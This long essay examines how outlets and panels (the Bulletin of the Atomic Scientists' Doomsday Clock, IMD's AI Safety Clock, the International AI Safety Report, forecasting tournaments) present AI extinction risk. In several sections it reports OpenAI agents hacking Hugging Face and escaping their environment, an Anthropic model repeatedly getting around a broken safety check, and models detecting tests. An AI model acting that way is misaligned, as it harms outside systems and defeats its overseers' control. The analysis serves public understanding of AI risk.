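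The Bulletin devoted its September 2023 magazine to the hype, peril and promise of AI. ChatGPT wrote the introduction on Mecklin's behalf (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), and two professors argued that anyone worried about humanity should fear humans more than AI. In "Popping the chatbot hype balloon", Goudarzi (2023) suggested that people could judge the fears better if they understood how chatbots work and how much human labour goes into them. In October the science writer Susan D'Agostino interviewed Bengio about taboos among AI researchers and why the top experts disagree (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*, he argued that AI could develop faster than governments can regulate it. One of the statement's most prominent signatories therefore made his case,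 but five months late and in a separate article.

The Science and Security Board treated the disagreement most openly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2024 Clock statement, *A moment of historic danger*. The board fairly summarized the debate in two sentences, writing that some respected experts feared existential risks from AI, that the point was "highly contested", and that other experts found such fears speculative and a distraction from present harms.

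The board also argued that AI can physically threaten people only if it is linked to devices that act on the world. On this view, if someone connected a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT, the existential threat would come from the weapons, not the AI. This argument is less convincing, because a capable system might obtain access that nobody meant to give it, or pay or persuade a person to act on its behalf.

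Contributors have continued to disagree. A Bulletin essay, excerpted by the Stanford security centre CISAC as *Today's AI Threat*, compares AI to the slow, uncertain cascades of nuclear winter instead of the sudden destruction of nuclear war. In a memo included in the Bulletin's list of AI articles, Walter Scheirer urged Donald Trump to base policy on "real—not speculative—concerns". Goudarzi's own approach also changed. Her *Introduction* to a set of essays in December 2025 presented both the people who expect human-level AI soon and the people who call this hype (Goudarzi, 2025). She quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who wrote that there was "nowhere near a consensus view" on the coming decade of AI.

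In its detailed text on disruptive technologies for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board discussed AI-designed pathogens, AI in nuclear command, and false information, but no longer mentioned the extinction dispute. Omitting a question that divides experts may be sensible in a joint text, but readers of the 2024 statement at least learned that the question existed.

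The Bulletin's AI articles of 2026 have mostly dealt with things that have already happened. One in January covered the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. The database had 861 entries by the end of 2024, half of which had appeared since 2022. In May, the Cambridge astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris wrote about AI agents in an article that Transcend reprinted as *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (2026). She described a King's College London wargame experiment in which commercial models played the leaders of nuclear-armed countries. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games, although no single move broke their safety rules. Peiris concluded that developers check each step an agent takes but have no reliable way to check where the steps are leading.

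A reader can accept this argument without believing in superintelligence, so it suits a divided readership. The article needed firmer editing, though. Peiris called the study small but did not report how often people escalate when they play the same game, so it's hard to know how alarming the result is. She also cited an "independent assessment" that found no leading company with a credible plan against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The link leads to the Future of Life Institute, the funder of the Bulletin's AI series, and the article should have named it.

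### One claim in four places

Writers have presented the claim that AI could cause human extinction with very different levels of confidence. The Bulletin has mostly called it disputed, while the campaigners at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hardly hedge. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the institute's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence would end up wanting, and that people would lose any conflict with it.

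According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the institute is so blunt because its leaders sincerely believe what they say and think the public is tired of carefully tested messages. Other people in the field prefer a moderate tone because it keeps universities and governments willing to listen. Critics can't reply inside a book they didn't write, so objections had to come from reviewers. One reviewer, Kraus (2025), stated his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

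Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of possibilities, from one in which making AI safe is fairly easy to one in which it is impossible, and does not claim to know which is true. The company's employees have been less restrained. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research on controlling future systems, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes Coxon admitting that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. Anyone can answer a post on X, but no editor picks out the good answers or asks the author to respond.

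Specialist publications were more critical of the book than its subject might suggest. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. Collier's *More Was Possible*, in Asterisk, was harsher, complaining of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the authors never fully explain. Both magazines depend on donors who worry about AI, so they deserve credit for criticising the best-known argument on their donors' side. Still, neither review offers the perspective of an author like Bender, who thinks the whole discussion is a diversion.

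The claim also changed as other people repeated it. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article on Hubinger changed "the next decade" to "this decade", which brings his estimate forward by about six years. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* quotes Amodei's 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". That phrase covers much more than extinction, but the number is easier to remember than the qualification.

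People on opposite sides exaggerated AI's part in the setting of the Clock. The Future of Life Institute sent its subscribers a newsletter headed *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), although AI was only one of the dangers behind the setting. AI Frontiers' sceptical article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also overstated AI's part, saying that fear of AI in nuclear decisions had grown so great that the Bulletin moved the Clock.

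Corrections are the weakest point in all four places. A printed book stays unchanged until the next edition, posts on X drop out of sight within days, and Goudarzi's 2025 introduction does not refer to her 2023 article. Readers have to compare the texts to find out whether an author has changed their mind.

### Too much balance or too little

Journalists learned about false balance from climate reporting. For years some newspapers gave a few doubters about as much space as the many scientists who had shown that people were warming the planet, and readers came away thinking the question was open. An editor covering AI who printed a denial that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would make the same mistake. The extinction question, however, is open, so a magazine that left out serious sceptics would mislead its readers.

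Balance is also empty when an editor puts a one-line dismissal beside a one-line warning, because readers can only choose the speaker they like better. To answer the warnings, for example, the Los Angeles Times quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks. He called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help the companies recruit. He may be right about recruitment, but that has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound.

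Presenting every dispute as one between two camps also hides what the camps share. Bristow and colleagues find that people in both camps generally think companies take their responsibilities too lightly, and support many of the same policies. They also list questions on which people don't divide by camp, such as whether anyone should be free to download powerful models. A debate between someone who predicts catastrophe and someone who dismisses the risk leaves out people who think extinction is unlikely but still want strict controls on AI companies.

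A venue with one view avoids these problems and can go deeper, because its writers needn't argue about first principles every time. This is an advantage for a research forum. But for a public magazine, I think too little disagreement is the more serious fault, because a careful reader can notice when one published argument is weaker than another but can't notice an argument the editor never commissioned. The Bulletin's stated prejudice against extinction doesn't cause this problem, since hardly anyone favours extinction. An AI magazine can adopt the same prejudice without deciding in advance that AI will cause extinction.

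### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. She wrote that developers had long expected such an attack and that the best engineers still did not know how to prevent one.

Some experts objected to the word "rogue". A Scientific American report opened by describing an agent that "went rogue" and "ran amok", but quoted Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, who said the model had no malice and was doing what its training had optimised it to do. In another Scientific American article, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the model had been given a task and had cheated.

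This is largely consistent with the views of people who fear extinction, though it sounds like a rebuttal. Their argument has never depended on malice. They worry that a very capable system will pursue a badly specified goal and treat people as obstacles, and Torr himself described the incident as a case of misspecified goals. Peiris's article includes a smaller example from Anthropic, in which a model repeatedly tried different ways to get around a broken safety check. Anthropic concluded that the model was only trying to finish its task.

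The incidents therefore weakened one sceptical view, that agents breaking out of their limits are science fiction. They also weakened the board's 2024 argument that the danger would come from bad human decisions to put AI in control of important systems, because nobody had decided to give these agents access to Hugging Face. A sceptic can fairly reply that the agents gained access to computers, not weapons.

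The incidents did not show that AI could kill everyone. Breaking into a company's servers is far easier than defeating every attempt at control, let alone causing human extinction. In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from bringing about the use of nuclear weapons, though this might change if militaries build AI into decisions about using them. Guerrero-Saade gave his "sci-fi" verdict two months after the hack. Experts who accept the same facts about July still disagree about how quickly such behaviour will become more dangerous and whether engineers can fix it in time. An editor should now commission articles on those questions rather than on whether agents can misbehave.

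### Methods for an editor

Paired essays work only if both authors answer the same question. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that contributors to MIT Technology Review gave opposite answers. One saw no realistic route to extinction from present-day capabilities, while another pointed to developments once dismissed as speculative. Both could be right, since one was writing about today's systems and the other about the future. The editor should specify the event and period under debate beforehand, let each author read the other's draft, and ask both what evidence would change their minds. The choice of authors matters too. When the Bulletin published Wilson's criticism of Bethe and Garwin, all four replies were hostile, and including a historian who agreed with Wilson would have made the exchange more useful.

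Authors should also say how sure they are. "AI could cause extinction" is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand and a chance of one in two. Oppenheimer's committee did much better in 1949. Its forecast specified a weapon, a probability and a period, so anyone with access to the secret report could check it later. Critics of the extinction argument complain that its supporters have no evidence for the probabilities they attach to catastrophes. An editor can meet this objection by asking where a number comes from and, if it is personal judgement, saying so next to the number.

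A corrections record should cover outdated facts as well as mistakes. Scientific American's July report described one agent, Toner mentioned two models, and by September the Los Angeles Times was reporting a swarm of 700 agents. These accounts may all be compatible, because many agents can run on the same model, but someone who reads only the July report will underestimate the scale of the incident. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a guide on a personal website, Dubach labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. A magazine could use the same labels for major incidents, add dated notes to old articles, and list all the changes on one public page.

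Readers need to know when they are reading an opinion. Scientific American applied that label to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in which Vermeer, a RAND researcher, doubts that AI could easily do so. The label means that the conclusion is his rather than the magazine's. He may still have evidence for it. Goudarzi's May 2023 article would have been better as two pieces: a short report quoting both Bender and a signatory, and a signed column giving Goudarzi's own doubts. Because Goudarzi also edits the section where a reply would appear, a different editor should handle any article that answers one of hers. Nothing suggests that she has kept anyone out, and the Bengio interview is evidence that she hasn't.

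## Issuing a joint judgement: the Doomsday Clock, an AI clock and the International AI Safety Report

A panel that issues a joint judgement has to agree on one text, whereas an editor can print two essays that contradict each other. The panel behind the Doomsday Clock also has to agree on one number. Two joint judgements about AI now appear regularly. One is a Swiss business school's copy of the Clock, and the other is the International AI Safety Report, a long document without a headline number.

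### How the board sets the Clock

The Clock's first setting involved little analysis. Langsdorf drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 partly because it looked good to her, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. Rabinowitch then decided when to move them, talking to scientists and policy experts in many countries and explaining his reasons in the magazine. After he died in 1973, the Bulletin's leadership took over, and the Science and Security Board has set the Clock since 2008, according to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock*.

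The board now works as follows:

1. It meets twice a year, in June and November according to CNN (2018), to discuss events, policies and trends.
2. Its members consult colleagues in their own fields and ask the Board of Sponsors for its views.
3. They judge whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time.
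4. They agree on a new setting or confirm the old one.
5. In late January the Bulletin announces the time and publishes a statement, which Mecklin edits.

The board can also move the hands at any other time. Bronson said it chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because the members had already taken the rising tension into account. The board didn't move the hands after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 either. When the University of Chicago reviewed its page that October, the page still gave the January time.

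The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published biographies of the board's 17 members with its January 2026 statement. One of them, the management consultant David Kuhlman, is a member only because he chairs the Governing Board, and he does not help set the Clock. Of the other 16, seven have worked largely on nuclear weapons or nuclear policy, three on climate and energy, and two on health and biosecurity. Only Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is an AI researcher.

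Mitchell is also a well-known sceptic. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI does not pose an existential threat. In September 2026, Holz, the astrophysicist who chairs the board, called AI an extremely urgent threat, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese report of an American interview. Their opinions may have moved closer since 2023, but readers can't tell from the Clock statement, which contains no vote count or dissenting opinion.

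The sponsors whom the board consults have become less distinguished, at least as measured by the number of Nobel laureates among them. There were 16 in 2015, 15 in 2018 according to CNN, 13 at the 2020 clock setting according to Popular Science's *The Doomsday Clock is now closer to midnight than ever before*, and eight by January 2026.

### The settings, and what the board wrote about AI

The board and its predecessors have moved the hands 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. The last move away from midnight was in 2010.

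| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | A treaty against most nuclear tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and a treaty to cut arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | A North Korean test; climate change counted for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and inaction on climate |
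| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapsing arms treaties, climate change and false information |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on any of the dangers |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers and a "failure of leadership" |

AI was one of several reasons for the 2026 setting. The board's most detailed argument about AI concerned nuclear command. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) notes that the head of US Strategic Command expects people to make the final decision on using nuclear weapons but can imagine AI in the systems that advise them. The board argued that people who depend too heavily on a system they can't inspect may be in serious danger even if they keep the final decision. In its biosecurity section, the board warned that AI tools can now design working viruses, that few safeguards prevent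 misuse, and that companies have little incentive to add any.

Two of the statement's four recommendations deal with AI. The board asked governments and industry to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to make biological weapons, and asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command. Both requests are sensible, and the governments could act on them. But the board did not ask AI companies to do anything about systems escaping their developers' control, which six months later became the year's most prominent AI danger.

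The board's shortage of AI specialists may also affect its accuracy. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release, *Failure of Leadership* (2026), the comment on AI came from Steve Fetter, a professor of public policy who has worked mostly on nuclear weapons and the environment. He said that Trump had "banned states from crafting their own AI regulation". The executive order of December 2025 instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and states continued to regulate AI.

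### What the critics say

Critics often complain that nobody knows what a second on the Clock measures. Alex Barasch, writing in Slate, criticised the Bulletin for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it, and the journalist James Ball made a similar objection in the New Statesman. The board's own guidance makes the problem worse, because readers are apparently meant to be just as worried whether or not the hands move. In 2024 the board left the hands where they were and warned that this did not mean the situation had eased. In 2025 it told readers to take a move of even one second as a sign of extreme danger.

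The Clock also combines dangers that differ in kind. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in 2016 that this "grab bag of threats" can paralyse people who might have managed a smaller task, such as preventing accidental launches. Tristin Hopper of Canada's National Post argued that climate change, though serious, is a much smaller danger than total nuclear destruction. Bronson conceded on a University of Chicago podcast that it is much harder to say what "before" and "after" midnight mean for the climate, although she pointed out that some climate damage can't be undone.

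James Pethokoukis applies the complaint to AI in *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from the newsletter fasterplease. He thinks the board treats AI as worsening every other threat and ignores how it reduces risks, for example by helping to run electricity grids on clean power. That is somewhat unfair, since the board did credit AI with important discoveries about proteins, but he is right that it did not weigh any of AI's benefits against its risks when it set the time.

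The third problem is that the board has little room left to show how bad a really bad year was, unless things improve first. In 2015 it moved the hands forward by two minutes, from five to three. The same step today would take them past midnight. In 2017 it moved them by less than a minute for the first time, according to the statement reprinted by the World Economic Forum (2017). It did so because Trump had been president for only a few days, but every move since has also been less than a minute: 30, 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds.

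Finally, nobody can prove a setting wrong. If no catastrophe follows, the board can reply that people were lucky or that they listened. Steven Pinker, the cognitive psychologist, calls the Clock a political stunt and points out that it stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but at five in the much calmer year of 2007. Rabinowitch wrote that the Clock was meant to register basic changes in the level of continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle. That could explain why it didn't move for the Cuban crisis, which lasted less than two weeks. It doesn't explain why the Clock was set closer to midnight in 2007 than in the years around 1962, when no treaty yet limited the superpowers' arsenals.

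The Bulletin's main reply is that the Clock is a metaphor. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), which reprints an interview from 2021, Bronson said it works because it is simple and blunt. The Bulletin asks its experts to set aside all nuance and decide whether things are getting better or worse, which she called "very, very uncomfortable". The Clock gets people talking about subjects that usually put them off. Some write to her to complain that she is scaring their children, and others thank her for acknowledging what they already felt.

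This is a fair defence of having a clock, but the Bulletin doesn't stick to it. In the same interview Bronson said that the Clock "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe", and the 2026 statement calls it a recognised "indicator" of the world's vulnerability. Journalists follow this lead, and PBS News' *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) told its audience that the announcement rates how close humanity is to ending. If the Clock is only a metaphor, only the direction of a move is informative, not its size. The board could admit this by announcing each January whether the world is safer, about as safe or less safe than a year ago, and why, which would be less dramatic but more honest.

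*Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse*, The Telegraph India's reprint of a New York Times article, cites unnamed critics who worry that repeated warnings will eventually be ignored, like those of the boy who cried wolf. Settling whether they are right requires evidence about how readers respond to repeated warnings.

### Scoring a clock and scoring a forecast

Other people can score a forecast that gives a probability and a date. Suppose that in January 2026 a panel had given a 30% chance that, before the end of the year, an AI system would break into an outside company's computers without anyone telling it to. One simple measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

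- If the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09.

OpenAI's agents did this in July, so the imaginary panel would have scored 0.49. A panel that said 5% would have scored about 0.90, which is much worse, and one that said 80% would have scored 0.04. One result doesn't prove that a panel is bad, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But after fifty such questions, the average score would show whether its forecasts deserved attention.

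The squared error also discourages exaggeration. If a panel believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, it should expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right stays the same whatever the panel announces, and the first is zero only when the panel announces what it believes. A panel that believes 30% and announces 30% should expect a penalty of 0.21. If it announces 90% to frighten people into acting, it should expect a penalty of 0.57. A board that sets a clock incurs no such penalty for alarming people more than its members' private opinions justify.

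The move from 89 to 85 seconds can't be scored for accuracy because the board attached no event, date or probability to it. Defining the seconds as probabilities would not help much. If, for illustration, the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1% at 89 seconds and inversely proportional to the seconds remaining, it would be about 1.05% at 85. Distinguishing those two figures by counting catastrophes would take roughly 180,000 years of observation at constant risk. No board can know the risk that precisely, so a four-second move can't be a measurement of it.

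Nobody will be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it happens, and until then any low estimate will look accurate. Panels can build a track record only on smaller, earlier events, and a good record on those doesn't guarantee good judgement about extinction.

### A clock for AI

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched an AI Safety Clock in September 2024. Its authors are Michael Wade, who directs the school's centre for digital and AI transformation, and Konstantinos Trantopoulos, a research fellow there. Midnight is the point at which what they call "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm. By this they mean a very capable AI system that acts without human oversight and can affect the physical world.

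The AI clock's team draws on its own reading, the opinions of outside experts, and software that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. It then assesses how sophisticated AI systems are, how independently they act, how much they can do in the physical world, and whether laws and company policies are keeping up. It doesn't publish a formula for converting these assessments into minutes.

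The first setting was 29 minutes to midnight. By the summer of 2025 the clock stood at 24, and IMD (2025) then moved it four minutes, its largest step so far, to 20. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March, and it was still there in September. Because the clock has only moved forward, readers may extrapolate, and a straight line through these settings would reach midnight around the late summer of 2028. IMD makes no such prediction, and says it is not even sure that uncontrolled AI of this kind will ever exist.

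IMD's clock improves on the original in one way: it covers a single danger, so readers know what the minutes refer to. In other ways it is weaker. "Significant harm" could mean a long power cut or millions of deaths. Two authors at one school are a much narrower group than the Bulletin's board, and Wade also runs AI courses for executives, so the clock helps advertise his other work. Many of the developments listed in the March update, such as job cuts at the payments company Block, chip exports to Saudi Arabia, and sales of Chinese robots, are only loosely connected to uncontrolled AI. The FAQ on the project's page still gives the reading as 29 minutes.

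The Bulletin's board should copy one part of the March update, in which Wade and Trantopoulos named in advance the developments that might lead them to move the hands again. One was frontier models coordinating with other AI systems and acting more independently. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in attacking Hugging Face. This seems to be a clear case, yet in September the clock had not moved. Wade and Trantopoulos may have been waiting for their next regular review, or they may have thought the incident less important than it looked. Because they had named this kind of development in advance, readers can ask them why the clock had not moved.

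IMD describes most experts' predictions about AI as speculative opinions and its own approach as more rigorous, though it's hard to see why. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years is guessing, but other people can argue with the number and compare it with someone else's, which they can't do with a clock reading of 18 minutes to midnight.

### The International AI Safety Report

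Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the British government asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, a week after the Clock announcement and shortly before an international summit on AI in New Delhi.

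The report's mandate is to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. The writers do not recommend particular policies. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summary for policymakers line by line. Giving the writers the final say protects them from political bargaining, but it also makes it easier for a government to distance itself from the result. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to TIME.

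The International AI Safety Report handles dissent by describing it. For example, the 2025 edition states that experts disagree greatly about how likely people are to lose control of AI within the next several years. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A Clock setting can't convey this range of opinion, but the description doesn't show how many experts hold each view. A policymaker would want to know whether three or forty out of a hundred experts think loss of control is likely.

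The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. It reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

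The first of these judgements was tested within six months, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment in July. This looks like a loss of control, but the report had defined the term as AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to get it back. OpenAI did manage to contain its agents, so the judgement held, though perhaps only just. More importantly, readers can use the definition to check whether the judgement held, which they can't do with the Clock.

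The International AI Safety Report has two weaknesses as a joint judgement. It is very long, so most people who hear about it will see only someone else's summary. It also uses words such as "plausible" and "likely" without fixed meanings, whereas the IPCC has a published scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The report could adopt such a scale for predictions about the next year or two without claiming to know the chance of extinction.

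### Panels that give probabilities

Some researchers collect numerical forecasts directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They forecast alone, then argued in teams for months and revised their estimates, but this hardly brought the two groups closer. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

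One of the tournament questions that has since been settled was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters put this at 2.3% on average and the experts at 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025, which gives squared errors of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. This is embarrassing for both groups, but it is useful for readers of their longer-term forecasts to know that they underestimated how fast AI would improve. The institute found little relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so the results don't show which group's extinction forecasts to trust.

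| | Doomsday Clock | IMD's AI Safety Clock | International AI Safety Report | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of about 16, one of them an AI researcher | Two authors at a business school | The chair and writers | Each participant alone |
| Danger covered | All man-made catastrophes | Uncontrolled AI | Risks of general-purpose AI | Several, each with its own question |
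| Result | One time | One time | A long text | Probabilities with dates |
| Treatment of dissent | Not published | Not published | Described in words | Visible in the spread of numbers |
| Can events prove it wrong? | No | Hardly, except for signals named in advance | Some statements | Yes, for questions that end |

### What a credible AI panel would need

The Doomsday Clock's single time suited the danger it was designed for. In 1947 midnight meant nuclear war, which the magazine's readers knew was possible. AI experts disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable catastrophe. A single time would hide that disagreement, so it is unsuitable for AI risk.

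An average would hide disagreement too. If 16 members of a 20-person panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 5% and four put it at 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. A minister couldn't tell from either figure that a fifth of the panel thinks the odds are even. The panel should publish all 20 answers, with names if the members agree, and let each group explain its answer in a page. It should also collect the answers before the members meet, because people who hear a famous colleague speak first tend to move towards that colleague's number.

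Writing the questions takes more care than answering them. A question about "catastrophe" should define the word, for example as the deaths of at least a million people within a year, and set a date by which it must happen to count. Most of the questions should cover only the next year or two so that the panel builds up a record. The panel could ask whether an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and keep running for a week against its developer's wishes, or whether a frontier AI company will report that one of its models gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Each January the panel could print last year's answers, including any that were badly wrong, next to what happened.

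Choosing members is harder for an AI panel than for the Bulletin, because so many of the best-informed people work for frontier AI companies. The panel could reasonably let a few of them give evidence, and perhaps publish their forecasts separately, but leave the joint judgement to people without a financial stake. The Bulletin already does something like this with Kuhlman, who sits on the board but doesn't help set the time. The panel would need several AI researchers who disagree with each other, because one AI specialist out of 16 is too few for a body that judges AI, whatever that specialist believes. It would also need some members from outside the field who understand weapons failures, epidemics or financial crises.

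Several other parts of the Clock's procedure would suit an AI panel. The members of a small, named board can meet often enough to know one another's arguments, which a hundred contributors can't. Two meetings a year and a fixed announcement date allow journalists and officials to plan for the result. The right to act between announcements is valuable if the panel lists beforehand what would prompt it to do so, because the year's most important event in AI may happen months before the next scheduled announcement. The board also addresses its requests to particular governments, so readers can check a year later whether those governments did what it asked.

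One reasonable objection is that probabilities of unprecedented events can look more precise than they are. An official who hears "3%" may also conclude that there's nothing to worry about, even though few people would board an aeroplane with a 3% chance of crashing. 凤凰网 reports that when an interviewer in September put to Holz other researchers' estimate of about a 10% chance of extinction, he welcomed it as a sign that the world could finally discuss these risks. That is probably the right attitude to any single figure. A panel could reduce false precision by asking for ranges on long-term questions and keeping exact percentages for short-term ones, where it would soon learn how accurate it had been.

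## Reaching the public and policymakers, and checking the effect

A warning can reach millions of people without changing their minds, and even if it does change them, laws may stay the same. Publications usually report the size of their audience because it is easy to count. Finding out whether readers changed their opinions requires an experiment or a series of polls. Showing that a government acted because of a warning is even harder, because officials hear about a danger from many sources and seldom say which one persuaded them.

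### Being seen

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports 500,000 website readers a month, but its auditors check only its accounts, not its readership. Mecklin says about half of the readers live outside the United States, which he attributes to the decision to publish online. He also says about 50% are under 35 and 70% are under 45, while a chart in the 2025 annual report shows 46% under 35 and 62% under 45. The figures may cover different periods, but the gap is a reason to treat any publication's own numbers as approximate.

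News events bring in many of these readers. The Bulletin's most-read article of 2025, by Richard Nephew, argued that destroying Iran's Fordow enrichment plant would not end the Iranian nuclear threat. It had over 431,000 page views but only about 16,500 returning users, so most readers were probably newcomers looking for expert analysis of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran that June.

The Doomsday Clock reaches people who have never read the magazine. Mecklin says strangers at parties look blank when he names his employer, then recognise the Clock. Its modern fame owes a lot to a joint announcement in January 2007 at the Royal Society in London and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which Benedict arranged and later described to him. Stephen Hawking was the main attraction, a well-known design firm redrew the Clock for free, and a sympathetic institute lent its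 publicity team. CNN broadcast the announcement live, and ABC and CBS interviewed Benedict. This is her own recollection, but she includes disappointments. The *Chicago Tribune* thought that adding climate change had diluted the message, and the *New York Times* took several more years to treat the Clock seriously.

Advocacy groups also help the Bulletin publicize the Clock. Before each announcement, the Bulletin gives them publicity material and suggests how they might use the Clock in their own work. Groups including the Future of Life Institute then send emails and write opinion pieces about the Clock. An AI publication could easily do the same, but it would look less independent if it also reported on those groups.

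The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video it paid an established creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow had 1.8 million. The Bulletin's own events had about 55,000 YouTube views in 2025, so it doesn't have a mass audience for video either, despite its famous name.

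A campaign that wants to be seen should therefore work with people and outlets that already have an audience, as Benedict did with Hawking and CNN. This part of the Bulletin's practice carries over well, because Hinton and a few other AI scientists are famous enough to attract news coverage. The Clock doesn't carry over, because it was sixty years old by 2007 and a new symbol would start with no recognition. View counts don't show whether anyone watched to the end or believed what they heard.

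### Agreeing with a warning and being changed by one

Three days after the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began surveying American adults about it. The 2,407 respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the US population. They estimated that 59% of adults agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

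The 59% agreement doesn't show that the statement changed anyone's opinion, and an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. When respondents gave a percentage chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, the mean was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. In April, when the survey offered words instead of numbers, 66% called extinction "not at all likely". The wording of the question seems to affect the answers at least as much as any warning does.

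Rethink Priorities could also compare everyday worry in June with its April survey. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. These changes may reflect a real rise in worry or only sampling error, which arises because each poll reaches different people.

Suppose that two polls each question 1,000 randomly chosen people, and that about half give a particular answer. The standard error of one poll, which measures its typical chance variation, is

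√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.58 percentage points.

For the difference between two independent polls, the squares of the errors add up:

√(1.58² + 1.58²) ≈ 2.24 points.

If opinion hasn't changed, 95% of such pairs of polls will still differ by up to 1.96 × 2.24, or about 4.4 points. A rise in concern about AI from 49% to 52% may therefore be only sampling error. Detecting a real change of two points would require about 4,800 people in each poll.

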